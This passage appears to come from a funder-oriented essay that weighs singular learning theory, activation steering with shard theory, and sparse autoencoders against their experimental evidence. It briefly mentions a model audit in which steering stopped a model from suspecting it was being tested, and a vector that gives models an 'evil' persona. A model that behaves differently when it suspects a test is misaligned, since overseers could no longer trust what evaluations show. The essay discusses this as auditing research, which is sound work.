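The estimator nevertheless keeps producing sensible patterns. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob explains them with ordinary thermodynamics. A weight on a spring has an average stored energy of half the temperature, in suitable units, and each extra spring adds the same amount. Replacing energy with loss and temperature with 1/(nβ) gives the estimator's reading of 1/2 for the loss w². The estimator measures what physicists call a heat capacity, and Lau and colleagues make the same comparison. A heat capacity exists whether or not the system has singularities, so Vaintrob would like researchers to use that name.

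Vaintrob accepts that the theorem is correct for a fixed network and enough data, but objects that "enough" may be absurdly large, in the worst case exponential in some power of the number of parameters. The theorem also requires an exact singularity, which almost any small imperfection removes, just as adding 0.0001w² changed the learning coefficient of w⁴ from 1/4 to 1/2. Vaintrob admits that this argument is weak by itself, because many mathematical models work much better than their worst case, so he adds two examples where SLT seems to fail.

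A published analysis of networks learning modular addition treats each neuron's incoming weights as a random draw from the same distribution, with the right answer emerging from the average over many neurons. Experiments have confirmed its exact predictions about Bayesian learning. In this account, the main part of the free energy comes from the number of neurons, each with a certain amount of freedom, and no single singularity controls it. The resulting coefficient need not be rational, whereas SLT's always is. Experiments can't tell a rational number from an irrational one, but the two accounts also differ in how the estimated coefficient should change with the number of neurons and with nβ, which experiments can measure.

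The other example is a two-layer linear network that learns to reproduce a fixed matrix. The matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space in different directions) determine everything about the learning. SLT makes an interesting prediction when some of them are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger than zero. In the weight matrices of real networks, however, most singular values fall off gradually, with the i-th roughly proportional to i to the power −0.3 to −0.5. With an exponent of −0.4, if the first value is 1, the tenth is 0.40, the hundredth 0.16 and the thousandth 0.06. The 500th and 501st differ by less than a tenth of a percent, so there is no natural cutoff below which to treat the values as zero. Vaintrob reports that SLT's prediction fails to match the true Bayesian answer for any choice of cutoff, even in how the free energy grows with the amount of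 data.

Lau and colleagues had their greatest success with the same family of networks as in this example. They reduced the rank of about half of their matrices, which made some singular values exactly zero, and every matrix fitted the theorem's assumptions. Vaintrob's matrices differ only because they have many small singular values where theirs had zeros. Vaintrob leaves out much of the mathematics and concedes that learning one matrix may be a poor model of training a whole network. The argument is therefore a strong reason to run the experiment, but a weaker reason to believe its result in advance.

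The work that Vaintrob admires includes measurements of how networks respond to changes in the data, which *Patterning* later used to choose training examples. Watanabe discovered some of the general links with thermodynamics that such work relies on, so SLT would still deserve much of the credit for the ideas even if the singularities it studies turned out not to matter in practice.

### The case for SLT

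SLT researchers can reply that they used the theory to decide what to measure. Earlier researchers judged the flatness of the loss by its curvature, using the logarithm of the product of the curvatures in all directions. In a network some of these curvatures are zero, so the logarithm is undefined. In many networks, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out also changes the curvatures, even though the network computes the same function. Lau and colleagues proved that the LLC stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates like this rescaling.

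However, their proof applies only in the limit as the tolerance shrinks to zero, and they point out that the volume at a fixed tolerance has no such guarantee. Users always run the estimator at some fixed scale, so the relevant evidence for them is the experimental check with rescaled weights, which the estimator passed.

The theory also provides exact values for testing the estimator. Without Aoyagi's formula, nobody would know whether an estimate of 5,000 for a large linear network was accurate. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes the exact coefficient when the loss is a polynomial in two parameters, and proposes using the results to calibrate samplers. Such small cases can reveal a faulty sampler with little computation, but even a perfect sampler's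 reading can differ from the exact coefficient. For the loss a²b², the exact coefficient is 1/2, but Cai calculated that a perfect sampler at nβ = 10,000 would read only about 0.43 with the pull that Cai used. Adjusting the sampler until it read 0.5 would therefore make it worse.

SLT researchers have also begun to deal with the problem of scale. Urdshals and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and Murfet that β controls resolution, so that the walk in effect samples a simplified version of the loss. For w⁴ + 0.0001w², the simplified version is w⁴, and the estimator gives its exact coefficient, 1/4. This is a good answer when small and large effects are clearly separate, but the singular values of Vaintrob's matrices have no gap, so it is unclear what the simplified loss would be.

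Some people hoped that SLT would explain why neural networks seem to prefer simple functions, since Bayesian learning favours low learning coefficients. Joar Skalse objected in 2023 that this explanation is circular. The coefficient measures how easily a particular network can represent a function, so it's no surprise that the network favours functions with low coefficients. Explaining the preference for simplicity would also require showing that these functions are simple in some independent sense.

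Lau and colleagues, including Daniel Murfet, agreed with Skalse on this point and gave an example. Their model has one parameter, w, between 0 and 1, and computes w⁸ times a very simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The simple function is at w = 1 and has a learning coefficient of 1/2. The lookup table is at w = 0, where the loss is extremely flat, and has a learning coefficient of 1/16. A Bayesian learner using this model would favour the lookup table.

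They find the example contrived, because the parameters of a real network act more like the source code of a program than like a dial between two finished answers. They think the LLC may track simplicity in the independent sense in neural networks, but they leave this for future work. Murfet and his colleagues seem right to concede the point. The LLC still measures complexity for a given architecture, which is enough for comparing copies of one model during training. Comparing different architectures by their LLCs would need the link to independent simplicity, which nobody has proved.

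### Applying the deletion test

The deletion test gives different answers depending on what the user takes the reading to mean.

| Claim deleted | Derive the method? | Run it? | Read it as complexity at one scale? | Read it as SLT's coefficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average rise in loss near w₀ shows how much freedom the parameters have at that scale | No | Yes | No | No |
| The walk explores the neighbourhood properly | No | Yes | No | No |
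| Singularities control the free energy at realistic amounts of data | Yes, from thermodynamics | Yes, but β needs another justification | Yes | No |
| Gradient descent favours the same solutions as Bayesian learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A low coefficient means a simple function in any architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third claim is the distinctive part of SLT. Researchers don't need it if they only want to notice when a network changes during training, but they do need it to predict from a current estimate which solution the network will favour with a thousand times more data, because that prediction depends on λ staying the same as n grows. *Patterning* also relies on the fourth claim when it predicts the result of ordinary training.

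Similar methods also existed outside SLT. Lau and colleagues note that some earlier measures of flatness add random noise to the parameters and record the average rise in loss. Apart from the scaling, the main difference is that the LLC walk is weighted towards settings with low loss, while the older methods shift the parameters without regard to it. Adding plain noise is therefore an obvious baseline. Shirodkar (2026) provides another in *Measuring Dead Directions*, estimating the number of effective parameters from the curvature of the loss, with one pass forwards and backwards through each block of the network. Across networks trained with seven different optimisers (methods of updating the parameters), this ranked the blocks much as the LLC did, with rank correlations of about 0.8. By contrast, a single LLC reading on the largest Pythia model took three and a half hours on a high-end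 graphics chip. The LLC estimator may still detect things that faster curvature measures miss, and a funder should ask for examples.

Few of the successes on ordinary networks make SLT's distinctive claim much more probable. If the claim is true, the LLC should rise as a language model learns and fall when training favours flatter regions. But a heat capacity should do the same if Vaintrob is right, so the likelihood ratio for such results is close to 1. The results on linear networks show that the estimator can recover SLT's coefficient where exact singularities exist, but not that such singularities exist in a language model.

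### A result that would favour SLT

Shirodkar has looked directly for singularities in trained networks. Strong weight decay, which keeps pushing parameters towards zero, can kill a neuron by shrinking its incoming and outgoing weights to almost nothing. If we then scale both sets of weights back up by a small amount s, the neuron's effect on the output grows as s^k, where k depends on the activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's total input into its output). The exponent k should be 2 for the common ReLU and GELU functions and 3 for squared ReLU. SLT's coefficient for that direction is 1/(2k), which gives 1/4 or 1/6, compared with 1/2 for an ordinary direction.

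In image classifiers trained from scratch, Shirodkar measured 3.00 for squared ReLU and about 2.0 for GELU, across two strengths of weight decay and three random starts. For linear networks with three, four and five layers, the predicted values were 3, 4 and 5, and the measured values were 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07. The procedure chose which part of each curve to fit without using the predicted value. Singularities of the kind SLT describes therefore form in some trained networks.

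This is still only modest evidence that they control learning. Once a neuron is dead, one can predict k with calculus alone, without SLT. The dead directions were also rare, making up 0.1% to 4.4% of the total in a set of small modular-addition networks, so counting them hardly changed the estimated coefficient. A popular image model that Shirodkar tested after further training had no dead neurons, only directions in which the network's symmetries make the parameters redundant. Shirodkar describes standard language-model training as a phase in which such structure has not yet formed.

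Measuring the LLC of one network over a wide range of nβ would distinguish the theories better. If a singularity determines the estimate, it should settle at a level that researchers can calculate beforehand from the architecture, and stay near it while nβ grows a thousandfold or more. If Vaintrob's account of gradually falling singular values is right, the estimate should keep drifting. Vaintrob says that it does not settle as SLT predicts in the cases of interest, but for a fair test, researchers would publish the predicted level and the range of nβ first, and include a prediction from the crowd-of-neurons theory for the same network.

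Suppose reviewers gave a flat stretch at the predicted level a probability of 0.6 if singularities control the free energy and 0.05 if they don't. Finding it would raise belief in that claim from 0.2 to 0.75 (a likelihood ratio of 12). Not finding it would lower belief to about 0.1, if the sampler was working. The experimenters could test the sampler first on linear networks with some singular values exactly zero, where the right answer is known, and then replace the zeros with small values like those in real weight matrices.

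## Activation steering and shard theory

Alex Turner and his colleagues developed their version of activation steering while studying a maze-solving network. People have taken the method's success as support for shard theory and for two other claims that are easy to confuse with it.

### The cheese vector

Langosco and colleagues trained a family of small networks to move a mouse through mazes, with a reward whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese. Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these networks, which had 3.5 million parameters, in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. During its training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went for it and sometimes walked past it towards the top-right corner. In mazes where the routes to the cheese and the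 corner split, it reached the cheese 69% of the time.

Turner wondered whether a simple subtraction could make the mouse ignore the cheese. The procedure has four steps.

1. Show the network a maze with the mouse on its starting square and the cheese in place, and record the activations about halfway through the network.
2. Erase the cheese from the picture and record the same activations again.
3. Subtract the activations without cheese from those with cheese. The result is the "cheese vector".
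4. Let the mouse move through the maze. At every step, subtract the cheese vector from the current activations and let the network finish its calculation.

Suppose the network had only two activations, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without. The cheese vector is then the difference, (1, 1). If the activations at a later square would have been (0, 0), subtracting the vector changes them to (−1, −1), and the network continues from there. The real vector had 32,768 entries.

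On the starting square the method can't fail, because (1, 3) − (1, 1) gives exactly the activations without cheese. The same vector also worked once the mouse had moved, which was not guaranteed. Across 100 mazes, subtracting it greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the fork. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so not just any disturbance would have had this effect. However, the team had tried the subtraction at every available layer and kept the one that gave an interesting result.

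Grietzer suspected that subtracting the vector only hid the cheese. The network might keep a record of where the cheese is, and the subtraction might erase that record without affecting whatever makes the mouse pursue cheese. This would explain why adding the vector did almost nothing, since the network could already detect the cheese. It also predicts that a vector from one maze will work in another only if the cheese is in nearly the same place, which is what the team found. But if the subtraction only hid the cheese, the mouse should behave exactly as it does in a maze without cheese. It often did, but in some mazes it behaved differently.

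A similar dispute arose over another of the team's edits. They found eleven channels (grids of activations) that tracked the cheese's position. Setting a single activation in one of them to a large value often drew the mouse to a different part of the maze. They described this channel as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese. A reader asked why it wasn't just the network's belief about where the cheese was. Turner replied that he would count changing that belief as part of changing the motivation, since any motivation must eventually break down into parts that are not motivations. That is probably true, but if an edit to a belief counts as an edit to a motivation, it is hard to see what result could show that the team had not edited a motivation. The reader's distinction also matters in practice, because someone who gives a false belief to a clever system that makes complicated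 plans may have no idea what it will do next.

### The top-right vector and GPT-2-XL

The team conjectured that subtractions like this one can deeply change many of a model's alignment-relevant properties without retraining, and called this the "algebraic value editing conjecture". For example, one might record a language model's activations on a prompt that invites nice answers, subtract its activations on a prompt that invites nasty ones, and add the difference to the model's activations to make it nicer.

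A colleague objected that if this were true, the maze network should have more than one such vector. Turner agreed and decided he would become much more pessimistic if he couldn't find another within a day. He had already tried and failed in January. This time, after five minutes' thought, he gave his first idea a 30% chance of working, and it worked. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when a path led all the way into the corner. Turner therefore subtracted the activations for an ordinary maze from those for the same maze with such a path added. Adding this "top-right vector" sent the mouse towards the corner, even in other mazes. When he combined it with the cheese vector, the effects roughly added up. Subtracting it did little, and adding too much of it made the mouse's behaviour incoherent.

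The team then used GPT-2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter language model on which they tried the "Love" minus "Hate" vector. In their most careful tests, they subtracted the activations for a blank space from those for the word "weddings" and added the result to the model's activations as it continued the sentence "I went up to my friend and said". When they did this at the best layer, more than 90% of the completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% normally. The vector also made the model better at predicting sentences about weddings, and no worse at predicting sentences about shipping. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence did not have the same effect.

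The team failed to give the model a conditional instruction, such as to shout whenever it mentioned a goose. They also spent an hour looking for a vector that would make it speak French and didn't find one, although a reader later got a smaller version of GPT-2 to drift into something like French. The printed examples make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the team showed the best of three attempts, or the best of thirty for the opening example.

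### Three claims that the success might support

| Claim | What it says | Evidence that bears on it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | Training gives a network several motivations, each active in certain situations | Which features of a maze predict where the mouse goes |
| Algebraic value editing conjecture | Simple vectors can deeply change many properties that matter for alignment | How well steering works on new tasks, compared with other methods |
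| Linear-direction view | A network represents a concept as a direction in its activations, and more of the concept as a larger amount of that direction | Whether different examples of a concept give similar vectors |

These claims can be true or false independently. A network could represent everything as directions and have a single fixed goal, or it could have many motivations stored in a way that no simple vector can change. The conjecture is mostly a prediction about the tool, so good results support it almost by definition. But they support it only for the kinds of change that researchers have tried, and changing the topic to weddings is not a deep change to a property that matters for alignment.

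The method relies most on the linear-direction view. Without some version of it, we would have little reason to expect a difference recorded in one situation to mean the same thing in another. One of the team's side experiments fits this view well. Turner thought it 75% likely that adding only half of the wedding vector's 1,600 entries would fail, but the completions became steadily more about weddings as the team included more entries. If later layers detect a concept by measuring how far the activations extend in one direction, and that direction is spread evenly over the entries, half the vector should give half the signal. For one prompt, though, 70% of the entries worked better than all of them, which this simple account doesn't explain.

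In a comment under the maze results, Turner also included in shard theory the claims that people can predict an agent's goals from the situations in which it earned its rewards, and that these goals consist of smaller parts that researchers can change separately. The deletion test is easy to apply to these claims, because someone who has never heard of them can derive the method from the linear-direction view, run it, and interpret the result as a change in behaviour. Only the interpretation "we changed what the network wants" needs anything like shard theory. Turner thought that shard theory, if true, made it more likely that a vector could activate a motivation such as being helpful, but making a model talk more about weddings doesn't test that.

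The mouse's ordinary behaviour is better evidence about shard theory than any of the vectors. Before the project, Turner used the theory to predict that the mouse would be more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the walking distance was the same. The team found this effect, and with four measures of distance they could correctly predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 83% of new mazes. Always guessing that it would was right in 69%. However, the straight-line effect disappeared from some versions of the analysis when they repeated it on another 10,000 runs, and one of the other measures had the opposite of the expected effect.

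Other people could also predict the effect without the theory. Before publishing the results, Turner, under the name TurnTrout, posted a questionnaire for readers, *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, and promised to publish the findings whether or not they were impressive. One respondent expected straight-line distance to matter because the network's architecture processes a picture in small overlapping patches and so can easily respond to nearby cheese. This respondent had talked to the team and may have picked up a hint. Another gave a 0.5% chance that the network had a single objective and a 99% chance that it had something stranger than one objective or several goals, and said the probability that it had several goals that depend on the situation "depends on your definition". These answers suggest that the team's findings were fairly likely even without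 shard theory, so the findings support the theory only modestly.

### Credit for the idea

Turner wrote that he would not have tried the project or its interventions without shard theory, and that the theory had helped throughout. He added that he had not yet carefully worked out how much credit it deserved, which would require reviewing the recorded predictions and the reasoning behind them. He was right to include that caveat, and a funder is unlikely to get a much clearer claim that a theory helped guide the research.

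The team says that earlier work on a "truth vector", rather than shard theory, inspired the subtraction. Researchers had been doing arithmetic with word vectors since 2013 and adding "smile vectors" to generated faces since 2016. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues steered a small version of GPT-2 by adding vectors, though they found each vector by optimisation instead of a single subtraction. Shard theory therefore deserves credit for getting this team to look, and perhaps for getting them to try such a crude method, but less credit for the existence of activation steering, which other people were already approaching. The Long-Term Future Fund and Lightspeed Grants, which helped pay for the maze work (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), could consider the money well spent without believing shard theory.

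A reader complained that "algebraic value editing" was a pretentious name because nobody knows what values are, and Turner replied that he had phased it out for that reason. The new name, "activation addition", would still be accurate if all three claims were false. The team warned readers not to assume that GPT-2-XL had a "wedding" direction just because a vector made it talk about weddings.

### What the forecasts can and cannot decide

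Turner recorded his probability that the method could quickly change a language model's values. After he published the top-right vector, readers gave their own forecasts. One thought the vector changed the network's perception but not its values. On this view, the mouse already valued both reaching the cheese and going up and right, and the vector made it act as though a path led into the corner. This reader gave an 85% chance that the method would work in language models for at least one vector.

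One could put these numbers directly into the likelihood ratio, using Turner's forecast as the probability of success if the vectors edit values and the reader's forecast as the probability if they edit perception. The last column shows how a success would then change the confidence of someone who began at 50% for the values reading.

| Turner's forecast | Reason for it | Ratio to the reader's 85% | Belief in the values reading after a success |
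|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, early in the project | The cheese vector had worked on a few mazes | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 35%, on 4 March 2023 | A few other vectors had failed in the maze network | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 65%, on 9 March 2023 | Further results, and related work by others | 0.76 | 0.43 |

The method's success in GPT-2-XL shouldn't lower anyone's belief in the values reading, even though the reader who rejected that reading was more confident of success than Turner was. Turner gave his overall probability of success, which averages over the possibility that he was wrong about values. Two people could both forecast 65% for different reasons. One might think that success has a 70% chance if the values reading is true and 50% if it is false, and be 75% sure that it is true. The other might give success a 65% chance either way. The first should treat a success as weak evidence for the reading (a likelihood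 ratio of 1.4), and the second should treat it as no evidence.

The two forecasts also answered different questions. Turner's was about changing something like a tendency to be nice, while the reader's was only about whether any vector would work, as judged by the team. The reader had seen the top-right vector, which Turner published after making his first two forecasts. The reader mainly worried that a language model's attention mechanism would interfere, which has little to do with values or perception. Turner's forecasts moved by 30 points in five days, more than the gap between his last one and the reader's.

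The 85% is more useful for limiting how much a success could have supported the values reading. If success was that likely on the perception reading, then even if the values reading made success certain, the ratio in its favor would be only 1/0.85, or 1.18, and belief in it would rise from 0.50 to 0.54. The questionnaire gives an even tighter limit for the maze results. One respondent gave a 92% chance that some edit to the activations could halve how often the mouse got the cheese without spoiling its trips to the corner, but only about 12% that the network's aims could be edited separately from its maze-solving ability in a way that did more than change where it perceived the cheese. This respondent therefore expected the cheese experiment to succeed even though they thought only perception was likely to be editable.

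To choose between the readings, researchers need an experiment for which the two predict different results. Someone could add the top-right vector in mazes where a path already leads into the corner. If the vector only creates the appearance of a path, it should have little effect in these mazes, but if it strengthens the attraction to the corner, the mouse should go to the corner more often. Another reader suggested adding vectors at later layers, where the network has presumably finished identifying what is in the picture. Turner recalled that the cheese vector did not really work at other layers. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the perception reading, because erasing the cheese from the picture itself works, so one might expect hiding it at the early layers to work too.

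The forecasts for individual vectors also give reason not to trust anyone's numbers too much. Three readers gave chances of 85%, 80% and 95% that the team would report a vector for speaking French, but the team reported that it could not find one. Turner has since asked for credit for his early 60% forecast, and he deserves some, since he wrote it down after seeing the method work on only a few mazes. The credit should be for his judgment about the tool, because the forecast doesn't show whether shard theory made him confident.

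### Other maze networks, and a network without goals

Turner made a cleaner forecast about the other maze networks. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15, which differed in the size of the region where the cheese could appear. Turner deliberately avoided looking at results for the other 14 and gave an 80% chance that the cheese vector would "visibly, obviously" work on at least seven. It worked on all of them, except that one network never went out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to change, and another did so too rarely to give a clear result.

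This is good evidence that the cheese vector was not a quirk of one network or of the layer the team had picked. If someone who doubted the tool had given the same outcome a 20% chance, Turner's forecast would beat theirs by a factor of four. But the result hardly affects the argument about values, because someone who thinks the vector hides the cheese would also expect it to work on the other networks, which share the same design and nearly the same task.

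Another researcher tried the method on a network that has no goals to edit, a small one that classifies pictures of handwritten digits. To make a "3 minus 1" vector, the researcher recorded the network's activations for one picture of a 3 and one picture of a 1, then subtracted the second set from the first. Adding the vector made the network less likely to label a picture of a 1 as a 1 and more likely to label it as a 3. The same happened with every pair of digits. Since a vector can push a network's output in the intended direction even when the network has no motivations, the same result in a maze is only weak evidence for shard theory.

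After the change, the digit network's average loss on the remaining digits rose from about 0.09 to 7.4, far worse than the 2.3 it would get by treating all ten digits as equally likely. The maze network could still find its way after a similar edit, and GPT-2-XL still wrote sensible sentences. This preserved ability needs explaining, and Turner himself was puzzled by it. Having separate motivations might explain it, but so might the networks' size or architecture. The digit experiment can't distinguish these explanations, especially since it used only one pair of pictures for each vector and one strength.

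### Steering against prompts and fine-tuning

The early experiments mostly compared steering with doing nothing or adding random numbers. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared it with the methods people would otherwise use. They tried to get Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters to work each of 500 concepts into answers to ordinary requests. Another language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the request and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one of them makes the overall score zero.

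They also measured how well each method detects a concept in a text. A detection score of 0.94 means that, given one text with the concept and one without, the method ranks them correctly 94% of the time.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning, three versions | 0.615 to 0.741 | not tested |
| Vector trained for both steering and detection | 0.543 | 0.938 |
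| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe used as a steering vector | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The difference between averages most resembles Turner's method, but it uses many examples instead of one pair. It did far worse than asking the model in a prompt, even though Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept on one set of requests and tested it on another. Steering with SAE entries did worse still. For making these models talk about a given subject, a funder would have done better to pay for a well-written prompt than for simple steering vectors. The vector that Wu and colleagues trained for this task did much better than the difference between averages, so the approach may have room to improve.

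Prompting has an advantage in this comparison because the concepts are easy to ask for. Many came from automatically written labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Steering was useful in the Sonnet 4.5 audit because the testers wanted the model to stop suspecting a test, and a prompt assuring it that the situation was real might well have increased its suspicion. The results therefore count against a broad version of the algebraic value editing conjecture, in which simple subtractions give good control over most properties, but they are compatible with a narrower version.

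The results give the linear-direction view mixed support. A single direction detects concepts extremely well, as the view predicts. But the linear probe, which detects concepts about as well as the difference between averages, scores less than half as high at steering. A direction can carry information about a concept without being the one the network uses to produce it. Shard theory makes no specific prediction about the detection or steering scores.

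### Why some vectors work and others don't

Steering can work on average and still often push a model the wrong way. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering for 36 behaviours on Llama 2, an older chat model with 7 billion parameters. For each behaviour, they averaged the differences between activations for answers that showed it and answers that didn't, then added the result to the model's activations while it answered new multiple-choice questions. Steering worked on average, but on about a third of the questions it made the answer with the desired behaviour less likely. That proportion ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

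Two measures predicted success: how cleanly the activations for the two kinds of answer separated along the steering vector, and whether the individual differences agreed with each other. If two examples give differences of (1, 0) and (1, 0.2), the average is (1, 0.1), which points in almost the same direction as both (a cosine similarity of 0.995, where 1 is perfect agreement). If they give (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), the average is (0.1, 0.3), which has a similarity of only 0.32 with each. Such an average can exist even when the behaviour has no single direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer treatment of the same work, Braun (2025) concludes that a straight line is too simple an approximation for many behaviours.

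This is useful to anyone applying the tool, because they can check the agreement before steering. It also suggests that the linear-direction view is true of some behaviours and false, or only roughly true, of others. A defender of the view could reply that some of the 36 datasets group several behaviours under one name, each with its own direction. That may be right, but they would have to split such a dataset and show that the parts can be steered.

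Braun and colleagues also found that vectors made with different kinds of prompt worked about equally well but pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. If each behaviour had exactly one direction, we might expect closer agreement. The vectors could still share a small component that produces the effect, since two vectors of length 1 whose only shared component has length 0.26 have a similarity of 0.07. These results come from one model answering multiple-choice questions, and they might not hold for longer answers.

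Part of the trouble may be the addition itself. Adding (5, 0) to the activations (3, 4) reduces their angle to the added vector from 53 degrees to 27, but also increases their length from 5 to 8.9. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* separates these two effects in seven language models. Concepts depended mainly on the angle, while the length affected how stable the steering was and what else it changed. This fits the idea that concepts are directions, and suggests that adjusting a vector's strength with a single number is a clumsy way to control them.

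### States that no prompt produces

Even when steering works well, it may put a model into a state that it would never reach from any prompt. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that, under realistic assumptions about how the model got its parameters, the probability that steered activations exactly match those produced by any prompt is zero. This holds even when the steering vector comes from the model's own activations. A model accepts prompts up to some maximum length, made from a fixed list of tokens, so prompts can produce only finitely many sets of activations. If you move one of these sets by some arbitrary amount, it will almost certainly not land exactly on another. Someone could design a vector to force a match at one token, but the activations would almost certainly differ again at the next.

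The theorem is about exact matches, so it would apply equally to a shift too small to change a single word. It doesn't rule out a prompt that comes very close, and it doesn't cover models that round their activations to a limited number of values. To look for close matches, Mishra and colleagues took a vector that gives a model an "evil" persona and searched token by token for a prompt of the same length that would produce the steered activations. On three small models, the closest tokens were still far away, and they usually spelled out the original prompt, which led to the original, harmless answer. A longer or better-chosen prompt might come closer. Earlier work on GPT-2-XL had found a cruder sign of the gap between steering and prompting, since its "Anger" minus "Calm" vector was nearly ten times as large as the activations it was added to.

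Steering can reach states that prompts can't, which makes it more valuable to someone with access to a model's internals but also means that safety auditors need to interpret its results carefully. If a steered model misbehaves, the auditor has learned that the model can produce the behaviour, but not that a user could cause it with a prompt or that the model would ever do it on its own. The same caution applies to the misbehaviour in the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

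The theorem doesn't help decide whether concepts are directions, because it holds for random vectors too. But it does weaken the steering evidence for shard theory. Shard theory is about the motivations that training gives a network and the ordinary situations that activate them, and a steered network is not in an ordinary situation. If adding a vector makes a model act greedy, the vector may have activated a greedy motivation that was already there, or it may have produced greedy behaviour in a model that had no such motivation. To tell these apart, researchers would have to predict from the model's training which ordinary situations should make it act greedy, then test the unsteered model in those situations.

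## Sparse dictionary methods and the superposition hypothesis

The superposition hypothesis motivates each term in the loss used to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs). But an SAE can do well on most of the standard tests without finding the features that the hypothesis describes, so success on those tests is not good evidence for the hypothesis.

### From the hypothesis to the training objective

Let x be a network's activations at some layer, a list of n numbers. According to the superposition hypothesis,

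x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ.

Each f is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and each a is the amount (zero or positive) of that feature in the current input. There are many more features than dimensions (m is much larger than n), but for any given input almost all the amounts are zero.

Researchers can see x, but not the directions or the amounts. If the hypothesis is true, though, there is some dictionary of m directions that can rebuild every x from a few entries at a time, and training an SAE is a search for it. The SAE's encoder calculates the amounts z₁ to zₘ from x, and its decoder adds up the dictionary entries in those amounts to get a reconstruction, x̂. Training lowers the average of

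‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using dictionary entries, weighted by λ. The true features would make the error zero and keep the penalty small. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a rule for which entries to use. TopK keeps only the k entries with the largest activations for each input, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

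However, the true features may not give the lowest loss. Suppose two features at right angles often occur together, each with an activation of 1. The two true entries reconstruct the pair with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single entry pointing halfway between them reconstructs it equally well with an activation of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. An SAE that has already found both features can therefore lower its loss by adding a third entry that isn't a true feature.

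A large enough dictionary can reconstruct activations well even if its entries are random. For example, we can split 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions into 20 groups of 160. To reconstruct an activation x, we find the direction in the first group that is closest to x, subtract x's component along it, and do the same to the remainder with the next group. The best of 160 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.26 with the remainder, so each step removes nearly 7% of the remainder's squared length. After 20 steps, only about a quarter of x's squared length is left, although we used no data to choose the dictionary. An SAE's encoder picks its entries in one pass and would do worse with the same dictionary, but the example shows why good reconstruction is weak evidence that the entries are right.

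### Testing SAEs on known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations for which the superposition hypothesis was true by construction. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made about 20 active at a time. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 dictionary entries and a target of 20 active entries, matching the true values. They measured recovery by comparing each true feature with its closest dictionary entry.

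In the easier setting, all the features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9%, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to its strict limit on the number of active latents for each input.

In the harder setting, feature frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, since features in real networks also seem to vary greatly in frequency. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Training does little to make an SAE learn rare features, because missing one barely changes the loss. A feature that is active once in 100,000 inputs accounts for about a two-millionth of the variance here.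 This is a problem for a plan to list every feature and check each for danger, because the dangerous ones may well be rare.

Even a recovered direction may be useless. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) also used artificial data, and counted a feature as recovered if some entry had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. In a well-trained SAE, 9% of these matches were inert, meaning that the decoder had the right direction but the encoder never activated the matching entry when the feature was present. In a degraded SAE, the figure was as high as 77%.

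### Partly random dictionaries

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three baselines that had random parts. The first had dictionary entries fixed at random directions. In the second, training could move the entries only slightly from random starting directions. The third had a random encoder, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each entry. The researchers trained everything else as usual. In the main experiment, each SAE had 73,728 entries and read activations from the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2.

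Besides reconstruction, they measured three things:

- For interpretability, a language model wrote a description of an entry from texts that activated it, and then predicted from the description which of 100 other texts would activate it.
- For probing, they found the entry that best separated texts on a topic from other texts, and used it as a classifier.
- For editing, they replaced some of the SAE's amounts for "Paris" with those for another city, such as Tokyo. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

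The trained SAE scored 0.90 for interpretability, 0.72 for probing and 0.72 for editing, while the best baseline scores were 0.87, 0.69 and 0.73. These figures make the baselines look somewhat stronger than they are, because no single baseline achieved all three. The results for BatchTopK show the difference:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one entry | Probing, five entries | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
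| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
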